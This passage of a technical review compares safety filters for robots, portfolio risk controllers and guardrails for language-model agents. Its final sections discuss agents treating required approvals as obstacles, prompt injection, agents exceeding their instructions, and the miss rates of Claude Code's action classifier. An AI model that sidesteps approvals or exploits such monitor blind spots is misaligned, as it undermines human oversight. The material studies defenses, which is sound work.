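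One system was almost the same as the vehicle in the braking example, but had a limit at each end of the track. The reward was highest 1 m beyond either limit, so it always drew the policy toward a violation. From starting states where safety was possible, FAITH had no violations and a higher average return than any other method without violations. Its return was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of an exactly calculated optimal controller.

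The multiplier method's results varied widely between training runs. A method that alternated between improving reward and reducing violations crossed the limit. Raising the penalty in ordinary PPO improved safety but lowered return. With a penalty weight of 100, PPO matched FAITH's low harm in the 350 runs that started too close to a limit to avoid a violation.

The other system was a simulated car on a circle task, similar to one that Oh and colleagues used in Safety Gymnasium. FAITH was the only method with no violations.

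### Training the policy with its filter

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of FAITH to measure their effect. Return fell most when they trained the car's policy without the filter and added the filter afterward. The average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 98.4 percent. The researchers suggest that a policy trained this way proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the stored experience and make it harder to learn a good filter.

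For the vehicle, the same change lowered the return only from −220.6 to −230.5. In the earlier quadrotor study, training with the filter raised the return by 7 percent. The benefit is probably largest where a correction disrupts what the policy was about to do next.

The weight $\lambda$ mattered most for safety. At a quarter of its usual maximum, almost every vehicle run had a violation, while the car, the other system, was safe in 95 percent of its runs. Doubling the maximum kept both systems fully safe, but the car's return fell from 19.2 to 17.9. Replacing the correction network with a search through 1,025 random actions took 18 times as long and made the car less safe.

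*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), another study that trains policies with the filter they will later use, reports that these policies learn to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* confirms the benefit on a simulated quadrotor. Its method, PS2-RL, first learns a fallback policy that returns the drone to a small region where a simple controller is proven to keep it safe. It then trains the task policy with a projection that permits only actions after which the fallback policy can still return the drone to that region. Training with the projection reduced tracking errors by 41 to 45 percent compared with adding it after training. Both versions were safe in every run. When the researchers switched off the projection after training with it, the drone broke its height limit in every run.

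### Training with a filter and then removing it

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this dependence. Their method uses a barrier filter during training and penalizes the policy for proposals that the filter has to correct. They tested it on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rate across 1,000 random layouts.

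| Training | Filter on afterward | Filter off afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than one that had never had a filter. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter, but the penalty alone worked almost as well. The filter mainly helped by preventing violations during training and, when left on, by raising the final success rate by about 6 percentage points. Using both was more useful when the researchers added random disturbances to the training. The resulting policy succeeded in 91.7 percent of layouts when tested without a filter, compared with 87.6 percent for the penalty alone.

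Yang and colleagues also ran their method on a real G1 without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when an operator's command would have steered it into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 m high. They report no success rates for these trials.

### Equal safety at different costs

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compares several supervisors and training methods on the same quadrotor maneuver, a vertical loop. The loop reached 3.5 m, above the 3 m ceiling, so a safe drone could not follow it exactly. The researchers trained each method from ten random starting points and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 runs.

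| Method | Safe runs | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed fallback policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL with its filter on | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Small penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

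Four supervised systems had perfect safety records, but the largest position error among them was six times the smallest. PS2-RL also followed the path more closely than the policies that broke the limit. Its learned fallback policy explains part of this advantage. The fallback could recover from 84 percent of the tested states, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one, so the filter had to block fewer maneuvers.

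CBF-RL's large error is partly due to the barrier function used in this comparison. Its filter could correct the drone's thrust but not its rotation, which is essential for flying a loop. A filter that corrected both might have done much better.

The system with the large penalty followed the path more closely than three of the four perfectly safe systems, and its worst violation was only 4 mm. A well-chosen penalty may be enough for a designer who can tolerate such a violation. PS2-RL's stronger guarantee requires an accurate model of the drone or a suitable simulator, and the researchers did not test PS2-RL on a real drone.

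### Trials on real robots

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated FAITH on a real G1 next to boxes that represented a person. The robot regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues reported no violation rates for the real robot and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delays. They also did not account for how hard the robot hits something, and the learned system has no formal safety guarantee.

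*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on the same type of robot, the G1. The robot had to copy a reaching motion that passed through a forbidden zone around a basketball, with a barrier filter active in every trial. The researchers compared policies trained without the filter to policies trained with their own method, CoFiT, which keeps the filter on during training, gives the policy information about the nearest limit and recent corrections, and penalizes proposals that need correcting. They applied CoFiT to two existing motion-copying systems, TWIST2 and SONIC, and ran ten trials of each version.

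| System | Training | Time in violation | Position error | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2 | Without filter | 46.9% | 9.4 cm | 5 of 10 |
| TWIST2 | CoFiT | 8.1% | 7.6 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC | Without filter | 7.6% | 5.5 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC | CoFiT | 5.2% | 12.2 cm | 0 of 10 |

With TWIST2, CoFiT improved both safety and accuracy. Under the policy trained without the filter, the robot kept reaching for the ball while the filter pushed its hand back, and in half the trials it thrashed so violently that an operator had to stop it. With SONIC, violations fell modestly, but position error more than doubled.

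Simulations with TWIST2 suggest that a policy needs information about its limits. Training with the filter alone reduced the time in violation only from 23.8 to 19.3 percent. Adding information about the limits and corrections reduced it to 5.0 percent, and adding the penalties reduced it to 1.7 percent. FAITH's policy already received the position of the protected region from a simulated laser scanner, which may be why it could learn from the task reward alone.

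*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive real-world measurements. A robot hand moved a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass into 4,800 target positions over 13.3 hours. Dropping the object counted as a violation. One policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system, and another used only a camera on the wrist. Each row covers 1,200 targets, in 24 runs of 50.

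| Input | Filter | Targets reached | Drops | Average targets reached before the first drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Off | 95.2% | 16 | 31.8 |
| Motion capture | On | 91.5% | 4 | 42.9 |
| Wrist camera | Off | 71.8% | 88 | 17.9 |
| Wrist camera | On | 66.7% | 46 | 26.0 |

With motion capture, the hand missed about 3.7 more targets for each drop the filter prevented. With the camera, it missed about 1.5 more, because there were more drops to prevent. These ratios apply if someone can pick up the object and let the hand continue. If the first drop ends the job, as it might with a real wineglass, the filter increases the number of targets reached.

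The filter learned to correct a finished policy and received a reward for every step on which the object stayed in the hand. Larger corrections reduced this reward, and a weight $w$ controlled the size of the reduction. The filter received $w$ as an input and trained with many values of it, so an operator can make the filter stricter or looser without retraining. In simulation, lowering $w$ generally led to fewer drops but also fewer targets reached. Chuang and colleagues chose a middle setting of 0.5 for the real hand.

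For the rubber duck, the filter at that setting lowered the share of targets reached more on the real hand than in simulation. With motion-capture input, the share fell from 92.1 to 91.3 percent in simulation and from 97.0 to 87.3 percent on the real hand. The two test procedures differed slightly. For each object, the researchers had also trained three filters and kept the one that reached the most targets in simulation, which can make the simulated drop look smaller than it is.

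## Measured trade-offs in portfolio management

Researchers test trading systems by replaying past prices, which is called backtesting. In one backtest on a falling market, a supervisor cut a portfolio's maximum drawdown from 53 to 26 percent. Nearly all of the improvement depended on a risk limit that changed from day to day. Two later systems had smaller drawdowns than simple alternatives in most tests, but much of the evidence in all three studies comes from the same market decline.

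### How RiPO corrects a portfolio

Li and colleagues built RiPO to pursue long-term profit while limiting short-term risk. Each day, its policy and risk controller go through these steps:

1. The policy, trained with TD3, proposes weights, which are the shares of the money to put into each of ten stocks. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the system can't bet against a stock or hold cash.
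2. The controller sets the day's risk limit according to the return it expects.
3. It measures the short-term risk of a portfolio with weights $w$ as

$$\sigma_p = \sigma_\beta + \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much each stock's daily return varied and how closely each pair of stocks moved together over the last 21 trading days. The term $\sigma_\beta$ adds a fixed 0.1 percentage points for the market as a whole.

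4. It applies the barrier condition, with a setting that lets one day use up at most 30 percent of the margin below the limit.
5. A solver finds the correction $c$ with the highest expected profit, $\sum_i c_i\,\Delta p_i$, among those that satisfy the condition. The controller estimates each price change $\Delta p_i$ from a moving average of past prices.
6. The system multiplies the correction by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the proposal.

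Suppose the limit is 1.5 percent a day and the portfolio's risk is 1.2 percent. At least 0.21 points of the 0.3-point margin must remain, so the next portfolio's risk can be at most 1.29 percent. If the limit drops to 1 percent overnight, the maximum becomes 0.79 percent, and the system has to cut the portfolio's risk by a third in one day.

The controller estimates the expected return from the system's own results over the last few days. In the falling-market test, the limit was 1 percent when this estimate was negative and 1.5 percent when it was more than twice the risk-free rate, the return on a safe government bond. Between those two points, the limit rose in a straight line. The risk-free rate was about 1.66 percent a year. If the controller compares daily figures, the limit reaches 1.5 percent once the estimate is only about 0.013 percent, so it will usually be 1 percent after a bad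 week and 1.5 percent after a good one.

The correction's weight also rises after losses. Let $x$ be the amount by which the average recent daily return falls short of the risk-free rate. Then

$$\lambda = (m+G)^{1-G}, \qquad G = \min\left(\frac{x}{v},\, 1\right)$$

The correction's weight, $\lambda$, equals its minimum, $m$, when there is no shortfall, and $v$ determines how quickly it rises as the shortfall grows. In the falling-market test, $m$ was 0.8 and $v$ was 0.005, so an average shortfall of 0.1 percent a day was enough to raise the weight to its full value of 1. In the rising-market test, $m$ was 0 and $v$ was 0.5, so even an average shortfall of 1 percent a day gives a weight of only about 0.02.

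### How much of the proposal survives

Unlike projection, the solver chooses the correction with the highest expected profit. Because the proposal is already fixed when the solver runs, that correction leads to the permitted portfolio with the highest expected profit, which is the same whatever the policy proposed.

In the earlier two-asset fund, which has a volatility cap of 20 percent, this solver would change both a 90/10 and a 10/90 proposal to 65.7/34.3 if recent prices favored the riskier asset. RiPO's controller can therefore increase a portfolio's risk as well as reduce it. Projection would leave the 10/90 proposal unchanged.

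The executed portfolio blends the solver's choice with the policy's, except at a weight of 1, where the policy has no influence. The solver therefore supplied at least 80 percent of the portfolio in the falling-market test, while the policy supplied almost all of it in the rising-market test. The two RiPO tests thus evaluate very different mixtures.

### RiPO in a falling market

Li and colleagues used shares in ten of the largest companies in the S&P 500, a US stock index. They trained the policy on prices from 2015 to 2019, tuned the settings on 2020 prices, and tested the system on prices from January 2021 to October 2022. The table gives averages over ten training runs for the full system and for versions without one or both of the adaptive mechanisms.

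| Method | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −24.57% | 50.89% |
| Policy alone | −24.26% | 53.39% |
| Controller with fixed limit and full weight | −23.32% | 48.85% |
| Controller with fixed limit and variable weight | −18.76% | 44.38% |
| Controller with moving limit and full weight | −6.69% | 25.56% |
| Complete RiPO | −6.58% | 25.77% |

At these annual rates, $1 million would shrink to about $600,000 over the 22 months under the policy alone and to about $880,000 under RiPO. A portfolio that has fallen 53 percent must gain 115 percent to return to its peak, while one that has fallen 26 percent must gain 35 percent.

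The controller with neither adaptive mechanism did barely better than the policy alone. Making the limit move reduced the annual loss by almost 17 points. The variable weight reduced the loss by about 5 points when the limit was fixed, but by only 0.1 points when the limit moved, which is well within the variation between runs. RiPO therefore did about as well when the policy had no influence as when it supplied up to 20 percent of the portfolio.

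The moving limit may have helped because it could be relaxed, rather than because it was well timed. In a crisis, every portfolio available to RiPO may exceed the limit, as happened to the two-asset fund. Li and colleagues handle this by relaxing the limit in steps until the solver finds a solution or meets a stopping rule. They describe this relaxation as part of the moving limit, so the version with a fixed limit may have lacked it.

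The variation between runs supports this explanation. At full weight, the solver's portfolio doesn't depend on the policy, so retraining the policy should hardly change the result. The standard deviation of annual returns across runs was 0.5 points with the moving limit and 5.5 points with the fixed limit, which is close to the policy's own 6.6. With the fixed limit, the solver probably failed on many days, leaving the policy's proposal unchanged. If so, much of the gain came from having a usable correction at all, and the study doesn't measure how much came from tightening the limit at the right times.

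The limit is also not a guarantee, because it is relaxed when every available portfolio is risky, which is when investors most need protection.

### RiPO in a rising market

For the second test, Li and colleagues trained the policy on data from 2015 to 2017, tuned the settings on 2018, and tested the system on 2019. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across ten runs, in percentage points.

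| Method | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12.1% ± 0.3 | 17.1% ± 0.1 |
| Policy alone | 15.7% ± 19.3 | 27.7% ± 9.0 |
| RiPO | 20.2% ± 14.0 | 22.6% ± 4.2 |

RiPO's average return was 4.5 points higher than the policy's, but the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the result is consistent with no improvement or even a loss. An equal-weight portfolio had a smaller drawdown than either. Since the settings gave the controller almost no weight, this test offers little evidence about supervision in a rising market.

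A manager would also have to know which settings to use. Li and colleagues chose a nearly inactive controller for the rising market and a dominant one for the falling market, but did not test either choice on the other market. In the falling market, changing only $v$ from 0.005 to 0.5 raised the annual loss from 6.6 to 11.7 percent and the drawdown from 26 to 33 percent.

### MASA

Two of RiPO's designers later worked on MASA, a system with separate agents for return and risk. Li, Tam and Yeung (2024), in *Developing A Multi-Agent and Self-Adaptive Framework with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe three components:

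- The return agent is a TD3 policy that proposes weights.
- The market observer estimates market conditions and suggests a risk limit.
- The risk agent is a solver that adjusts the proposed weights to reduce risk.

The return agent earns more reward when its proposal is close to the executed portfolio. This works like the intervention penalties in robot control.

The researchers used the ten largest companies in each of the Chinese CSI 300, the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the S&P 500. They trained and tuned the system on seven years of data and tested it on the next three, from September 2020 to August 2023. Each cell gives the annual return, then the maximum drawdown.

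| Method | CSI 300 | Dow | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.2% / 34.0% | 11.4% / 19.7% | 18.1% / 37.1% |
| Policy alone | 7.2% / 34.0% | 11.5% / 19.7% | 18.1% / 37.1% |
| MASA, neural-network observer | 8.9% / 31.8% | 13.2% / 19.9% | 22.5% / 26.5% |
| MASA, rule-based observer | 8.7% / 31.8% | 15.5% / 16.2% | 14.9% / 24.3% |

The policy alone performed almost exactly like equal weights on all three indexes. It had apparently learned little about which stocks to favor, so the comparison mainly measures what the solver and observer add to an equal split. The study also found that adding short-term risk to the policy's reward changed almost nothing on the CSI 300, but this is a poor test of that method because the policy barely departs from equal weights.

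The other CSI 300 comparisons give a rough idea of what each part contributed. The policy and solver without an observer returned 8.2 percent a year. Adding the neural-network observer raised this to 8.5 percent, and rewarding the policy for staying close to the executed portfolio raised it to 8.9 percent. Each change also reduced drawdown by about half a percentage point.

The choice of observer mattered more on the US indexes. The neural network did better on the S&P 500, where the rule reduced both drawdown and return. The rule did better on the Dow, where the drawdown with the neural network was slightly larger than with equal weights. An investor choosing an observer in 2020 could not have known which would do better on each index.

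MASA's advantage also shrank in larger portfolios. On the S&P 500, the version with the neural network reduced drawdown by 10.6 percentage points with ten stocks but by only 2.3 with 20 or 30. An equal split across 20 stocks returned 18.0 percent a year with a drawdown of 21.9 percent. An equal split across ten returned only slightly more and had a much larger drawdown. In this test, holding more stocks reduced drawdown more than adding the supervisor did.

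### MARS

*MARS* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) puts most of the risk control into a group of ten policies. Each policy has its own safety critic, which predicts a risk score from how concentrated the portfolio is, how much it relies on borrowed money, and how volatile it would have been recently. Training penalizes a policy only when the predicted score exceeds that policy's threshold. The thresholds differ, so some policies are cautious and others aggressive.

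A separate network uses market data to set the weight of each policy's proposal. The system takes the weighted average of the proposals, then applies a final overlay of fixed rules that limits any one position to 20 percent of the portfolio, keeps some cash, and forbids short selling. Unlike RiPO's controller, the overlay does not estimate the coming day's risk.

Chen and colleagues tested MARS on stocks from the Dow and from Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, with separate training for 2022 and 2024.

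| Test | MARS return | Index return | MARS drawdown | Index drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 2022 | −0.9% | −3.1% | 16.8% | 19.7% |
| Hang Seng, 2022 | −14.5% | −19.8% | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| Dow, 2024 | 29.5% | 15.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Hang Seng, 2024 | 16.2% | 24.5% | 7.4% | 17.1% |

MARS had a smaller drawdown than the index in all four tests. The last row shows a clear trade-off: MARS earned 8 points less than the Hang Seng index in 2024, with less than half the drawdown. On the Dow in the same year, it earned far more than the index with slightly less drawdown, so a smaller drawdown did not always come with a lower return.

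These results come from a single random starting point. On the 2024 Dow data, the system returned 12.0 percent with five policies, 29.5 percent with ten and 19.7 percent with 15. Chen and colleagues conclude that ten gives the best balance between diversity and complexity. A lucky run with ten policies could produce the same pattern, and RiPO's tests show how much results can vary between runs. The comparison with the Dow is also inexact, because Chen and colleagues describe a portfolio of 50 stocks from each index, but the Dow contains only 30.

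Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the network that weights the policies. Replacing its choices with equal weights reduced the 2024 Dow return to 17.1 percent. But the network did not favor cautious policies more in 2022, the bad year, than in 2024. In both years, it gave the cautious group about 35 percent of the weight on average and the aggressive group about 27 percent, although the weights changed more from day to day in 2022. The researchers did not test MARS without its final overlay, so the overlay's contribution is unknown.

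### Later designs and newer data

*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) uses a supervisor that leaves permitted proposals unchanged. The portfolio holds cash and nine funds, each covering one sector of the US economy. A language model reads the day's financial documents and rates several kinds of stress, but it does not predict prices or choose trades. The system uses these ratings to build a set of possible market shocks, whose size it sets from past errors on days with similar ratings.

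The supervisor then calculates the largest loss that the proposed portfolio could suffer from any shock in the set. If this loss exceeds a budget, the supervisor replaces the proposal with the nearest permitted portfolio. In tests on data from 2015 to 2023, including the crash of 2020, the policy alone earned 12.7 percent a year and exceeded the budget on about 4 percent of days. With the supervisor, it earned 11.7 percent a year and never exceeded the budget.

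The loss of one percentage point is a useful estimate of how much this limit reduces the average return, although statistical tests could not distinguish the two averages. The zero is less informative because the supervisor checks every portfolio against the same budget before executing it. A portfolio that passes this check can still lose more than the budget if the market moves outside the set.

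Other designs change how the policy learns or how much authority it has. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) starts from a rule-based portfolio and lets the policy correct it, which reverses the usual roles. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) adds a safety term to the training loss so that the policy learns to follow an investment mandate, and examines where violations still occur.

Better training data can also reduce drawdown. *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (2026) compared a policy trained with its scenario method with one trained by replaying history. In a group of highly volatile assets, the scenario method reduced drawdown from 41.6 to 23.8 percent and improved return relative to risk. This reduction is smaller than RiPO's, but the two studies used different assets and periods, so the figures do not show which approach works better.

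*AllocFlow* (2026) has the newest test data, from January to June 2026. Its policy, which relies on the reward to control risk, had a Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility) of 2.06 over those six months without retraining. RiPO's ratio in the rising market was 0.72. The new data extended *AllocFlow*'s test to 20 months, more than twice as long as those in the recent cryptocurrency trading studies it cites. The result is encouraging for reward-based risk control, but the test did not include a supervisor. Among the supervised systems described here, MARS has the most recent test data, from 2024.

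### What a backtest can establish

A backtest can show that a system would have handled a particular history better than an alternative, but it is weaker evidence that the system will do so again, because history contains few large market declines. The test periods of RiPO, MASA and MARS all include most or all of 2022. A rule that cuts risk after losses can do well in a long decline like that year's, but in a sudden crash followed by a quick recovery, it may sell after the fall and miss the rebound.

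The RiPO and MASA studies each used ten training runs and reported statistically significant improvements. The significance tests account for randomness in training, but every run used the same prices, so the tests don't measure how the results would vary across different market declines.

Cutting one period into many shorter tests has a similar problem. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) used 120 three-month test episodes, all between early April and late December 2023. The episodes overlap heavily, and many include the same autumn decline. The paper attributes a reversal in its results to this choice of period, not to the policy.

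Small accounting choices can also affect the measured results. RiPO's reward formula subtracts a transaction cost of 0.1 percent every day, whether or not the system trades. Over a year of 252 trading days, that charge alone would reduce a portfolio by 22 percent. If the reported returns include it, it accounts for most of the loss from equal weights in the falling market. Because the charge doesn't vary with the amount of trading, it also hides how much the controller's own trading would cost.

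The returns in the RiPO and MASA studies can't be compared directly. Both studies report results for an equal-weight portfolio of ten of the largest S&P 500 companies. RiPO's study gives a maximum drawdown of 51 percent, while MASA's gives 37 percent for a longer period that contains all of RiPO's test. With the same portfolio and costs, the maximum drawdown over the longer period would be at least as large, so the studies must have used different stocks or calculated the results differently.

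RiPO's risk estimate is prone to error because it relies on only 21 days of returns to estimate a covariance matrix, which for ten stocks contains 55 separate variances and covariances. Even for a single stock with well-behaved returns, a volatility estimate from 21 days has a standard error of about 16 percent. A solver that searches for high profit within a risk limit also tends to select portfolios whose estimated risk is too low.

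The estimate also reacts slowly. If a portfolio's volatility suddenly doubles from 1 to 2 percent a day, the 21-day estimate will be only about 1.3 percent after five days, still below a limit of 1.5 percent. Zarei and colleagues therefore use news, which may describe a crisis before it appears in past returns. Their method still has to translate the news into the right set of shocks.

### What a guaranteed drawdown limit would require

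Even a perfect volatility estimate does not limit the size of a loss, because it describes typical movements. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, derives the exact condition for a guarantee. Let $V$ be the portfolio's current value, $V_{\max}$ its highest value so far, and $d$ the permitted drawdown. The portfolio is certain to stay within its limit at the next step if and only if

$$\text{worst possible loss} + \text{trading costs} \le V - (1-d)\,V_{\max}$$

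The right-hand side is the cushion, the amount the portfolio can still lose. Suppose the portfolio's value peaked at $100, is now $90, and may not fall below $80. The cushion is then $10. If a stock can fall by at most 25 percent in a day and trading is free, the system can invest no more than $40 in it. If the portfolio falls to $82, the limit is $8. At $80, the system must hold only cash, and if cash earns nothing, the portfolio can never recover.

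RiPO can't follow this rule because it always invests all its money. With $90 in stocks and a cushion of $10, any fall of more than about 11 percent breaks the limit, even if the portfolio's estimated volatility is only 1 percent a day. The guarantee also depends on knowing the worst possible return in advance. If the designers assume a worst loss of 25 percent and the stock falls 30 percent, the $40 position loses $12 and the portfolio ends at $78, which is $2 below the limit.

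*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a barrier function directly to drawdown, but replaces the worst return with an estimate, the recent average return minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For a stock with an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percent, a multiple of 2 gives an estimated fall of 4 percent. The $90 portfolio could then stay fully invested, because the predicted loss is $3.60. But a fall of 12 percent would take it to about $79, below its limit.

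## Supervisors for software agents built on language models

A software agent built on a language model acts by writing text. To fix a bug, for example, it writes a command, another program runs it, and the agent reads the output before writing the next command. The language model is the policy, and developers often train it partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing tasks. The supervisor, which developers usually call a guardrail, is a set of rules or a second model that allows, blocks or rewrites each command or message before it takes effect.

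OpenAI uses a separate reviewer to supervise its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that optimizing an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat a required approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

### Actions in text and harms in context

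No equation predicts what a typed command will do, as one does for a vehicle's brakes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete a project's temporary files and rebuild the project. A file inside the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes only the temporary files in one project but the source code and its entire history in another. A supervisor that reads only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

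Whether an action is harmful can also depend on permission. A customer-service agent may issue refunds until a manager withdraws its authority to do so. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested guardrails on 40 such operations, each in two contexts that permitted it and two that did not. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A general language model, Qwen3.5-27B, classified all 160 cases correctly when given the policy and the evidence.

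Commands also lack a useful measure of distance. Two commands can differ by one letter and delete different folders, so projecting a dangerous command onto the nearest safe one makes little sense. Most supervisors instead substitute another action, or return the command to the agent with a reason and let it try again.

### A guardrail that corrects as well as refuses

Refusing to act does not help a car heading for an obstacle, so *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReGuard, a guardrail with its own fallback policy. In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car. At each step it received a description of the car's position, its heading and the distances to obstacles and road edges, then steered left, steered right or went straight. Colliding or leaving the road counted as a failure.

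The guardrail is a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which reads the same descriptions. It learns and acts as follows:

1. During training, it chooses actions in the simulator. After each one, the simulator returns the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which is negative after a failure.
2. From these distances, it learns to predict the smallest margin that will follow each action, using the discounted reachability equation described earlier with the sign reversed.
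3. In use, it checks the driving model's proposal. If the predicted margin is positive, the car executes the proposal.
4. Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes an action of its own, favoring those with a high predicted margin.

The training signal comes from what happens to the car, so nobody has to label text as dangerous. In the first test, each guardrail chose every action itself.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
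|---|---|---|
| Same training method, with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no driving training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no driving training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from text instead of exact positions lowered success by about 8 points. The comparison with GPT-5 is weak evidence about current models because they can reason for much longer, although a driver has little time for that.

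ReGuard rarely interfered unnecessarily, rejecting only 1 percent of the actions after which an ideal fallback policy could have kept the car safe. But it detected only 56 percent of the actions after which its own fallback policy would fail, because it overestimated that policy's ability to recover.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise other driving models. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, that they had trained to predict whether the next step would cause a failure. This classifier had the lowest failure rate because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger, but it did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal. Adding a fallback policy hardly helped, because a classifier that looks one step ahead often detects danger too late for the car to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driving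 model.

ReGuard can also correct messages. In another test, it gave written advice to a simulated human driver, played by a language model. Success rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. ReGuard was given the correct maneuver, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver. In a shopping task with a $50 budget, ReGuard brought seven of eight over-budget carts under the limit, but GPT-4o did equally well without special training.

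ReGuard needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Pandya and colleagues consider this an open problem for many kinds of software agent.

### Learning risk from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from recordings of the agent at work. For a household robot, an expert lists a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Thirty recorded runs per task show how often each combination of facts follows another. ProbGuard uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

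| Threshold | Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.3 | Stop | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | Stop | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.7 | Stop | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.9 | Stop | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.9 | Warn the agent and let it plan again | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Raising the threshold made the robot safer but much less useful. Warning the agent gave a better trade-off than stopping it. The robot completed almost as many tasks as under the loosest stopping rule and had half as many unsafe runs. The estimates are rough, since a formal guarantee would require at least hundreds of recorded runs.

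*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also returns feedback to the agent instead of ending the task. In tests with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, the guardrail reduced harmful actions by 65 percent on average. It also raised completion of the users' harmless tasks by about 10 percent, partly because the feedback directed agents back to the original request.

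### Written rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a simple language for writing rules that need no training. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. Before a bank transfer, for example, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a substitute action or tell the model to reconsider. Checking a condition takes a few milliseconds, and a person can read the rule to see why it fired.

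In household tasks, the rules stopped every dangerous instruction, such as pouring water onto a laptop, across ten categories. The share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so the result does not show how the rules would handle unlisted dangers.

Automatically written rules can be too narrow or too broad. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a coding agent from a tenth of the examples, and they caught 87 percent of the risky code in the rest. Some of the code they missed involved sensitive files that the examples had not named. In the household tasks, one of o1's rules banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

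Rules that match suspicious patterns can produce too many false alarms. In *StepShield* (2026), such rules caught 86 percent of dangerous cases but also flagged 78 percent of harmless ones. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4 percent of dangerous cases and flagged 5.6 percent of harmless ones. About 8 percent of the test cases were dangerous, so 60 percent of the judge's alarms were real, compared with 9 percent for the pattern rules. If only one case in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 2 percent of the judge's alarms would be real at the same error rates.

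### The action classifier in Claude Code

Danger is rare in everyday programming, so a deployed supervisor has to keep wrong blocks very low. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the supervisor for its coding agent, which replaces most requests for human approval:

1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check.
2. For other actions, including most commands, a language model makes a fast yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
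3. If the fast check flags the action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

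The test for wrongly blocked actions used 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. The test for misses used 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

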